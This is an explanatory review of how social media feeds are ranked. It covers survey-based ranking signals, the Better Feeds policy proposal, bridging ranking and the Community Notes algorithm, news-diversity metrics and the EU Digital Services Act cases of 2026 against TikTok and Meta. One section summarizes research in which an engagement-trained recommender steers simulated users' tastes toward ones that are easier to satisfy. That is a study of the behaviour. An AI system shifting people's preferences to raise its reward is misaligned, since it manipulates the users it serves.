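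The participants weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, and considered the imaginary person's social situation, rather than simply filling the feeds with worthy journalism. The study can't show how common the gap is, because it had only 20 participants and deliberately left out people who showed no gap. It does suggest that young adults can turn general values into particular choices when someone gives them time and a reason.

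### How survey answers get into the score

To predict survey answers, a company first shows a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a small random sample of users, next to a small sample of posts. Engineers then train a model on the features of the post, the user and the user's past behaviour. The prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + w₄ × P("worth my time")

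In the earlier example of the puppy and the neighbourhood quarrel, raising the weight of a comment to 15 put the quarrel first, by 0.71 to 0.53. Suppose the model also predicts a 60% chance that the user would say the puppy photo was worth their time, and a 30% chance for the quarrel. If these predictions are added to the scores with a weight of 1, the puppy leads again, by 1.13 to 1.01. With any weight below 0.6, the quarrel stays first. A company that surveys its users therefore still has to decide how much their answers count.

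*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of how companies do this. It is based on a one-day workshop with academics and staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items in this way. One company reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Several companies said that the same model worked better for some users and topics than for others.

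Even weak predictions can change what people see when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another Facebook analysis, a model trained on negative feedback, such as closing a post, reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10% and raised the share of posts that users called worth their time.

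The workshop participants also thought companies often gain in the long run from giving up some engagement. Several had found that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with whether users stayed, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. There is public evidence about content quality, which companies usually measure with paid raters or classifiers. Facebook gave one group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. After a month they were slightly more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it had classed as trashy, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

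These results suggest that serving people's considered preferences can be good for business, at least for a company willing to wait. They also make it harder to tell this view apart from the previous one, since a patient company that ranked for retention would have made the same changes. The two views differ on content that people regret but keep coming back to.

It is unclear how widely companies use surveys in ranking, because the companies at the workshop may have been unusually interested in alternatives to engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later review of industry practice, finds that their use is "far from pervasive". Companies worry about noisy answers and annoyed users, and often run surveys only to gauge users' general mood. Pinterest goes further and asks users about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, then uses the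 answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch.

### "Better Feeds": a policy for long-term value

In March 2025, 16 researchers and former industry staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, turned this view into a set of rules. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Better Feeds* (2025) that legislators have wrongly treated the choice as one between engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. Chronological feeds reward people who post constantly, and many users switch back to the engagement ranking when they can. Personalisation can also be useful when the ranking does not try to maximise engagement.

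They propose aiming instead for long-term user value, which they define by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". They think the best evidence for these is what users choose through controls and settings. Where few people use the controls, a company can look at which accounts users follow, survey a sample of users, or use the sample to predict other users' answers. It could also ask a small group of users to deliberate at length. Independent surveys of regret would serve as a check.

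The proposal for the United States has three parts, the first of which is disclosure. Companies would publish the data that goes into their rankings and the relative importance of each weight, though not its exact value. They would also publish how they measure long-term value and which metrics they use to judge the teams that build the feed. This last requirement would reveal whether a company that says it cares about well-being still judges its engineers by minutes of use.

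The second part concerns choices and defaults. Every platform would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and would have to respect what users say they do and do not want to see. The long-term feed would be the default for minors. A company that didn't know what benefits minors in the long term would have to give them a feed without personalisation, which would give it a reason to find out, since personalisation is valuable to the company. Moehring and colleagues propose a long-term default for adults as well in countries outside the United States, where there may be fewer constitutional obstacles.

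Defaults matter because few people change them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides like counts on posts: 0.72% of users turned it on when it was off by default, and 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure shows how many people would prefer to hide like counts if they thought about it. This is a difficulty for a proposal that treats settings as the best evidence of what people want.

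The third part is a permanent programme of holdout experiments. Each year, a company would freeze the product for a new group of users for at least 12 months, apart from changes made purely to prevent immediate harm. It would compare this group with everyone else on retention, surveys of their experiences and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. The company would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them. Without an auditor, the company could make its new product look good by neglecting the old one, for example by failing to retrain the models that serve the holdout group.

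This would be a big change for most companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's later survey found that few run holdouts for longer than a business quarter, and that a small platform may not be able to spare enough users. The results could also be hard to interpret. The companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop agreed that most ranking changes have too little effect on overall satisfaction to detect reliably. A published finding of "no difference" might mean that there was no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

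A more basic weakness is that each company would decide how to measure long-term value. Moehring and colleagues write that short-term engagement is not good enough and that predictions must be based on wishes people have expressed. Yet their disclosure rule would let a company report daily use over time as its measure, and a habit that people regret would score well on it. They kept the rule narrow because a stricter one might violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Their proposal is mostly a process standard, with a design standard for the long-term option and for minors' defaults. It would reveal a great deal about how companies define a good feed without requiring a particular definition.

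### Whether the answers can be trusted

One objection is that survey answers are sparse and come from an unrepresentative minority. Cunningham and colleagues reply that behavioural data has a similar problem, because a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments. Few users use the available controls either, and some do so strategically, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with. A company can reduce the bias in surveys by choosing at random whom to ask, but some bias remains because it cannot make people answer.

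Kleinberg and colleagues suggest another way around the shortage, using surveys to decide when to trust engagement. If people are happier after long visits to cookery videos and unhappier after long visits to gossip, the company can rank cookery videos by watch time and stop ranking gossip that way. This takes far fewer survey answers than predicting each person's opinion of each post. Some workshop participants hoped that generative AI would eventually let people describe the feed they want in their own words, which would provide richer data if enough people did so.

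Another objection is that people flatter themselves when they answer, though wording can reduce this problem. Staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that users answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Researchers have long used indirect questions of the second kind because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves. Kim and colleagues had their participants design a feed for an imaginary person for a similar reason. That may introduce a different error, since people often recommend to others what they would not enjoy themselves.

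Choices that people make in advance are harder to dismiss as self-flattery than what they tell a researcher. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who set limits on their apps accepted a real restriction. Their choices are evidence of how much time people want to spend on apps, but little evidence of which posts they would rather see.

More troublingly, this sensitivity to wording lets whoever writes the question influence the answer. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once sensibly offered options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". But former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous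 question that justifies a controversial change. It would help if companies published both the questions they use and the ones they tried and dropped.

### Preferences that the feed has shaped

Even a sincere and careful answer may reflect tastes that the recommender system helped to create. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why this could happen without anyone intending it. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them click more predictably. So a system trained to maximise engagement over months can get more of it by moving people towards those tastes than by serving the ones they already have.

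Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, and therefore easier to please. A system trained to plan ahead by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) pushed nearly all users towards one of these tastes. A system that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly.

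Their remedy begins by defining changes in taste that are probably harmless. One benchmark is no change at all. The other is the change that would have happened if the user had seen randomly chosen items, which stands in for life without a recommender system. They then reward the system for showing items that would also have suited these two alternative versions of the user:

objective = fit with current tastes + a × fit with original tastes + b × fit with tastes after a random feed

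In the simulations, all three terms had equal weight. The table shows the results for the system that planned ahead.

| Average score over a simulated history | Engagement only | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Fit with original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit with tastes after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

When trained only to maximise engagement, the system came to show people things they would not have valued at all with their original tastes. The added terms largely prevented this. A real company couldn't see its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated choices. When they used that model to train the system, the sum still rose from 3.36 to 15.52.

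The second system was trained to increase the sum, so the improvement in it is less impressive than it looks. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. They chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that nobody had measured how much of it happens on real platforms. Their model also represents the momentary tastes that determine the next click, not the considered preferences that this view is about.

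Defenders of the view can fairly say that this objection counts at least as much against relying on behaviour, since a system that changes what people want also changes what they click. But they can't answer it just by asking people whether they are glad of the change, because the system has already changed the people answering. Carroll and colleagues' benchmarks avoid this circularity, but they treat unfamiliar changes as suspect. If a music service gradually teaches someone to love opera, the added terms penalize that change unless a random playlist would have produced it too.

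## The view that a good recommender must also serve society

A feed could give every user what they endorse on reflection and still harm the public, because some of its effects fall on other people. Economists call such effects, like smoke from a factory, externalities. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers each get a cent's worth of pleasure from a post mocking cyclists. If the post makes them slightly ruder on the road, 100,000 other people might each lose a tenth of a cent. The drivers would gain $10 in total and everyone else would lose $100, but the drivers would still say they were satisfied if surveyed.

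Hostility is the most obvious harm of this kind. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences did little to reduce attacks on the other side, and the people attacked had no say in what it showed. False beliefs about opponents are another harm. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, mention the "perception gap", in which people think the other side's values are further from their own than they really are. Someone who makes this mistake may refuse a compromise that both sides would have liked. Poor information also affects other people, because misinformed voters help choose everyone's government.

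Users can't easily solve the problem by choosing better. A person who gives up insults they enjoy bears the whole loss but gets only a tiny share of the resulting calm in public life. Defenders of this view therefore want ranking to take account of people who aren't looking at the feed. Researchers dispute how much ranking contributes to the harm. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It has risen in many parts of the world as digital communication has spread, but Ovadya and Thorburn note that researchers still disagree about whether one caused the other.

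### Ranking by approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Ovadya and Thorburn define its goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which would allow "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They don't want to move everyone to the political centre. A post can succeed if opponents respond well to it, even if they still reject its conclusion.

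An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary popularity. In a town where 70% of users mostly drive and 30% mostly cycle, post A mocks cyclists, and post B explains a plan to fix a junction that is dangerous for everybody. There are two simple ways to score them:

average approval = 0.7 × drivers' approval + 0.3 × cyclists' approval

lowest approval = min(drivers' approval, cyclists' approval)

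| Invented figures | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among drivers | 90% | 62% |
| Approval among cyclists | 10% | 58% |
| Average approval | 66% | 61% |
| Lowest approval | 10% | 58% |

Post A wins on average approval because there are more drivers, but post B easily wins on lowest approval. To reach the top under the second rule, an author has to write something that cyclists can stand to read.

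Taking the lowest figure is the simplest version, but it gives every group, however small, a veto, and a company may estimate a small group's views poorly. Multiplying the two approval rates is less strict and still puts post B ahead, by 0.36 to 0.09. A company could also add either measure to its existing engagement score.

Ovadya and Thorburn call this pattern "diverse approval" and think it particularly promising, though they say the evidence for it is limited. They are more doubtful about showing people more posts from the other side, because some research suggests that doing so indiscriminately makes relations between the sides worse. One precedent for diverse approval is Polis, an online tool for public consultations that Taiwan has used to make digital policy. It groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements, then highlights those that win agreement across groups.

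### How Community Notes decides what to show

The best-known bridging system on a large platform is X's, which ranks corrections rather than the feed. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until February 2022, the platform displayed a note if at least 84% of the people who rated it found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that contributors tended to approve of notes from their own side and reject those from the other, so a one-sided group of raters could get a note published.

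Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the project's original name, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the leniency of this rater (u), since some people approve of nearly everything.
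- **fᵤ × fₙ** is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's (n). If both numbers have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.
- **iₙ** is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The model's only input is the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. It is fitted by finding the numbers that reproduce the ratings with the least error, so people who rate alike end up with similar values of fᵤ. The fitting also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for μ, iᵤ and iₙ than for the viewpoint terms. The model therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

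Suppose that 20 people, 17 from one camp and 3 from the other, rate each of two notes, and each note gets 17 helpful ratings. Both notes score 85% and would have passed the old test. The first note's supporters are the 17 people in the larger camp. If μ is 0.3, the model can reproduce every rating with iₙ at 0 by setting fₙ to 1 and fᵤ to 0.7 for the larger camp and −0.3 for the smaller one. The second note's supporters are 14 people from the larger camp and all 3 from the smaller one. Viewpoint explains little of these ratings, so iₙ has to rise to around 0.5. In the 2022 model, a note appeared publicly if iₙ was at least 0.40, and the model labelled it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. The second note would therefore appear, and the first would need more ratings.

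In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen in this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old rule reduced agreement by 22%. The new selection also raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. The researchers all worked at Twitter, but they randomly assigned which readers saw notes.

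The change may also have affected how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch and found that contributors divided less neatly into two camps, even among people active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The study had no control group and the programme was growing at the time, so something else may have caused either difference.

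Human raters still decide which notes X displays, but AI now writes most of them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer that the Community Notes team runs through an interface open to anyone. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes. Meta's version also depends on agreement among people who usually disagree, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

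Requiring broad agreement reduces the number of notes displayed and delays them. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and that the note appears on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a typical post's reposts happen within about 6 hours. AI writers should shorten the wait for a draft, but raters still have to agree on it.

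### Diversity standards and four ideas of democracy

Bridging rewards individual items, but researchers who study news recommenders have worked on a standard for the whole list, so that readers see a suitable range of topics and opinions. Which range is suitable depends on the role one thinks citizens should play in a democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) starts from four models of democracy set out by co-author Natali Helberger, an information law scholar.

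| Model | Topics | Tone | Share of each opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal: citizens know best what they need | Each reader's own interests | Whatever the reader prefers | No target |
| Participatory: citizens should play an active part | Largely the same for everyone | Some emotion, to prompt action | In proportion to society |
| Deliberative: citizens should reason together | Largely the same for everyone | Calm and impartial | Equal |
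| Critical: citizens should notice who goes unheard | Largely the same for everyone | Emotional, even provocative | Reversed, so that minority opinions lead |

Under the liberal model, a reader who wants mostly cat videos and celebrity news can have them, but the recommender should still cover major issues at times such as elections. This is close to the view that a good feed gives people what they choose. The other three models ask the recommender to depart from readers' tastes, each in a different way.

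Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures for telling the models apart. They cover how closely a list fits a reader's habits, how much different readers' lists overlap, how emotional the articles are, how the list balances opinions, and how often it mentions people from minorities. Most of the measures did not account for the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues then developed RADio, a framework that does, by comparing the mix a reader is likely to see with a target mix.

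Its core is a standard statistical quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(x) be the target share of opinion x. Let Q(x) be that opinion's share of the list, with higher positions counting for more, and let M(x) be the average of the two. Then:

divergence = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

It averages the distances of the target and the list from the midpoint between them. The score ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

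Suppose that 80% of available articles about a new airport favour it and 20% oppose it. A feed shows three favourable articles and then one opposing article. If the four positions have weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, the favourable articles get 88% of the total weight. The feed's divergence is 0.01 from the participatory target of 80/20, 0.13 from the deliberative target of 50/50, and 0.37 from the critical target of 20/80. Moving the opposing article to first place reduces the divergence from the deliberative target almost to 0 but raises the divergence from the participatory target to 0.06. Whether the move is an improvement depends on the model of democracy.

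These measures need software that can recognise the opinion in an article, a task that Vrijenhoek and colleagues call extremely complex even for humans. They suggest counting mentions of political parties in the meantime, but this would count an article that strongly criticises a party's policy as representing that party.

### Scoring posts with language models

Approval data has gaps too, because a new post has no ratings. Harmless posts can also win everyone's approval. If a cat video has 85% approval among both drivers and cyclists, it ranks above the junction plan under either rule. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that diverse approval could fill feeds with such videos without improving political discussion.

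They suggest adding signals from the content itself, such as a classifier's estimate of whether a post is contemptuous or dehumanising, or blames a whole group. Building such a classifier used to require many labelled examples for each concept. A language model can instead work from a written definition. An engineer might describe reasoning as "gives grounds for its claims and considers an objection", or compassion as "shows concern for people the author disagrees with", and have the model rate each post from 0 to 1. The ratings then become terms in the ranking score, like predicted clicks:

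score = lowest approval + 0.5 × reasoning

If the junction plan gets 0.8 for reasoning and the cat video gets 0, the plan now leads by 0.98 to 0.85. Engineers can revise the definition in an afternoon, apply it to a post that nobody has seen yet, and test several definitions on the same posts before changing anyone's feed. This makes it practical to rank posts by values that users have no button to express.

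GPT-4 and the readers gave similar results in the Twitter audit, which is some evidence that such scores can track human judgement. But a model that detects anger may still measure compassion poorly. It scores only the text, so it may give a high score to cruel things written politely.

Community Notes already uses language models to predict people's reactions. One model estimates whether a draft note addresses the claim in a post without adding opinion, and another predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Miller and colleagues report that these filters reject most drafts. Still, only about a tenth of the posts for which the AI writer submitted a note ended up displaying one. Some of the other notes never received enough ratings, so this is an imperfect test of the predictions, but it suggests that the models are better at narrowing down the candidates than at replacing the raters.

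### Agreement is not truth

Agreement between two groups is an imperfect test of truth, because both can share a false belief or one can reject a true one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), a campaign group, found that X was not displaying 74% of the accurate notes in its sample. Contributors agree least about the most divisive subjects, so corrections may be missing where false claims do the most damage. The AI writer could widen this gap, because it skips posts when its model predicts that a note is unlikely to be displayed.

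Wojcik and colleagues chose this kind of error deliberately, because they judged that publishing a bad note would do more harm than withholding a good one. The published notes seem to be reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines which found 97% of them entirely accurate. A feed can't justify the error in the same way, because it always has to show something. If it demotes an accurate but unwelcome article, a less important one takes its place. Bridging therefore makes more sense as one term in a score, alongside a separate measure of accuracy, than as the whole objective.

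### Calming conflict can protect the status quo

In 1900, a post demanding votes for women would probably have had low approval among men, so ranking posts by their lowest approval from any group would have placed it near the bottom. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the arguments that even destructive conflict can drive social change and that some groups are too abhorrent to build bridges to.

They reply that the aim is to make conflict better, not remove it. People can respect an argument they don't accept, so a movement could still reach its opponents with posts that explain its case. That helps a patient campaigner more than an angry one, and people with the strongest grievances may have good reason to be angry. But engagement ranking isn't obviously better for them, because it also spreads anger directed at them. A platform could limit the damage by giving bridging a modest weight, or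 by reserving some places for unpopular voices, as in the critical model.

Bridging can also reward prejudice. If many people on the left and the right share a prejudice against a small minority, a post that expresses it will score well with both. The post would score poorly under the lowest-approval rule if the minority were counted as a third group, but someone would first have to think of including them.

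### Someone must pick the groups and the values

Community Notes learns its viewpoints from the ratings, but its designers still made a choice by representing each viewpoint as a single number. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, which reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Their data came from a small American pilot, and they expected to need more dimensions as it grew. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a model with two axes of disagreement to the public data. If a note won support from both ends of the main divide but split people along another, a model with only one axis would have no separate term for that second split.

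Other technical settings affect whose opinion counts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes. This makes them look like the even-handed judges whose support should matter most, which could help someone who controls many new accounts. The 2022 version of the model also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed roughly half of all raters. Such filtering keeps out careless people and saboteurs, but it could also exclude someone who is often right when the crowd is wrong.

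Choosing the value is harder still. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced animosity between parties but increased support for partisan violence. A company that measured only animosity would have called it a success. Software can make such choices easier to change. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) describes a system that an operator can adjust from one democratic model towards another without retraining. People still have to decide which model to use and who should operate the system.

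Defenders can fairly reply that every ranking includes choices like these. Even ranking by average approval depends on the judgement that a large group should outvote a small one. But the fact that these choices are unavoidable doesn't give a company any particular right to make them for everyone else.

### Steering people for good ends is still steering

All of these methods try to influence how people think about public life or treat one another. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that whether a platform can do this without manipulating people is an open question. They argue that any system that directs attention has some influence, and that engagement ranking rarely gets the same scrutiny. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks existing feeds are neutral. But a company that sets out to change people's attitudes still owes them more explanation than one that changes them by accident.

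How far a platform steers people depends partly on what it measures. If it promotes posts that both sides liked, readers can still draw their own conclusions. Ovadya and Thorburn also describe a proposal to ask users how warmly they feel towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to relate the answers to what they recently saw. A ranking trained on that relationship would select posts for their effect on users' feelings towards the parties. Someone could reasonably accept the first method and object to the second, even if both reduced hostility equally.

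Openness helps to some extent. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and see why a note appeared. They can't do this with a feed that silently adds a compassion score. A company that can subtract points for contempt can also add them, and a government that controls the company could tell it to. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that developing this technology may be worthwhile only if the risk of such misuse is low enough.

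## The view that the law should forbid harms and leave the rest open

People who disagree about which car is best can still agree that a car's brakes should work. Product-safety law relies on this kind of agreement. It keeps dangerous goods off the market and leaves the rest to buyers' tastes. If the law treated recommender systems the same way, nobody would have to settle what a good feed is. People who judge feeds by clicks, by surveys or by how well they bridge divides could all accept that a feed shouldn't keep a 13-year-old up until three in the morning, or send one dieting video after another to a person with an eating disorder.

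This approach also requires less of governments. To define a good feed, a regulator would need to take sides in unsettled disputes about welfare and democracy, and it would gain a great deal of influence over what people read. If it only has to identify harms, it can often rely on existing knowledge. For example, doctors can diagnose an eating disorder even though researchers disagree about what well-being is.

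Defenders can add that a duty to assess and reduce risks works better than a list of banned features, because lists go out of date. A 2011 law against lurid thumbnails on YouTube would not have covered the watch-time ranking that YouTube introduced in 2012. Under a general duty, a company has to look for new dangers whenever it changes its system. It has the data and the engineers to do so, and the regulator checks its work.

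### How the Digital Services Act works

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, its main law of this type, in 2022. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, sets out the relevant provisions. The largest platforms' duty to assess risks comes from Article 34, which covers "systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning and use of their services. The Act doesn't define a systemic risk, but it lists four groups:

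- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on democratic processes and public security
- negative effects on public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include changes to the recommender system. Neither article mentions addiction. However, the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points to Recital 83, which refers to interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Recitals are introductory passages that guide how the law is interpreted. Article 28 separately requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them.

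The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. It first opens formal proceedings, after which it can impose interim measures or accept a company's commitments to change, according to EUbusiness. If it believes the company has broken the law, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators.

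If the Commission still holds its view, it may adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) estimates that Meta's maximum fine could exceed $12 billion. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties until a company complies (The Next Web, 2026). The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

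A case can also end without a fine. The Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's advertising transparency in May 2025, and by December it had accepted binding commitments from the company, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. That month, the Commission fined X in the first penalty under the Act. Computer Weekly puts the fine at £104 million.

### The Commission's preliminary findings of 2026

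In 2026 the Commission issued four sets of preliminary findings about how TikTok and Meta design their feeds and accounts. By early December it had not announced a final decision on any of them.

On 6 February the European Commission accused TikTok of "addictive design". According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how four features could harm its users: infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode". It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and that parents needed time and skill to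 set up its parental controls.

The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and replies to its questions, and on published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wanted TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

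Isola notes that after the investigation began, TikTok reported a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors, so the dispute is partly about whether a limit that people can easily dismiss is effective. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives the Commission some support, because the tool that reduced screen time made people wait until the next day to change a limit.

The European Commission made similar allegations about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It accused Meta of failing to consider autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations in its risk assessment, and of disregarding information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as short videos could lead to excessive use. The types of evidence were the same as in the TikTok case.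 The Commission wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, and a recommender system that was "less engagement-oriented".

Meta did not treat well-being as a separate risk. According to Isola, the company wrote in its reports that harm to physical and mental health could arise in every risk area, so it counted such harm when scoring the severity of each one. That is a defensible way to organise an assessment, but Isola found no dedicated analysis of the well-being risks of engagement-driven features, and the Commission's main complaint is that this analysis is missing.

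Meta replied that the findings did not properly account for its Teen Accounts, introduced since the investigation began, which let parents block Instagram at night or cap use at 15 minutes a day. Duffy also reports that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth-safety tools did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers criticised how easily young people could dismiss Instagram's time reminders. Meta answered that it had designed them as reminders, and that parents could set strict limits.

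The Commission's announcement gives no figures for how many people use Facebook or Instagram compulsively, or how much each feature contributes to that use. The Commission's file may contain such figures, but for now the public can't judge how strong that part of the case is.

On 24 July the Commission turned to minors' accounts on TikTok, this time relying on the duty to keep minors safe. Minors could make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account might see their videos, and TikTok could recommend the videos of 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. Taştan Sevinç (2026), in *EU preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of digital rules over minors’ safety*, adds that strangers could find even private accounts through other users' lists of followers. The Commission warned of unwanted contact, bullying and videos that stay online for life. These allegations concern the people a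 recommender system shows to others, not the people who watch. They are easier to check than a claim about compulsion, because the main evidence is what the settings allow.

In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission wanted TikTok to show a minor's posts, by default, only to users the minor had accepted, and to stop recommending minors' posts in its main feed. TikTok called protecting minors "a goal we share" and told The Next Web that teenagers' accounts had more than 50 preset safety features and were private by default. That does not fully answer the Commission, which objected to what happens when a minor switches to a public account.

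The findings of 6 November dealt most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission believes this can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists the risks as anxiety, body dissatisfaction and worsening eating disorders.

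The Commission found that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed did too little to reduce repetition. It also found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices, so pressing "not interested" may not be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a video gets one point for each 10% of it that a user is predicted to watch, and loses 3 points if the user has marked similar videos "not interested". If a user has marked dieting videos this way but is predicted to watch 90% of a new one, it scores 9 − 3 = 6. A cookery video that the same user is predicted to watch half of scores 5, so the dieting video still ranks first.

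The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It added that its users have direct control over what they see.

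A final ruling on any of this may be years away. The Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision against X. The last column of this table applies the same interval to the 2026 findings.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision at the pace of the X case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | July 2027 |
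| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | December 2027 |
| TikTok, minors' accounts | February 2024 | July 2026 | December 2027 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 | April 2028 |

On that timetable, someone who was 13 when the TikTok proceedings opened would be 17 when the last decision came, before any appeal. The decision against X dealt with matters such as its paid verification badges, and a feed's effects on mental health may take longer to establish. So although a general duty can cover new kinds of harm quickly, it is slow to enforce.

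### More specific rules for children

The Commission now wants to add specific rules for minors to the general duty. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s’ use of social media* reports that 13- and 14-year-olds could use "mini accounts", set up through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day.

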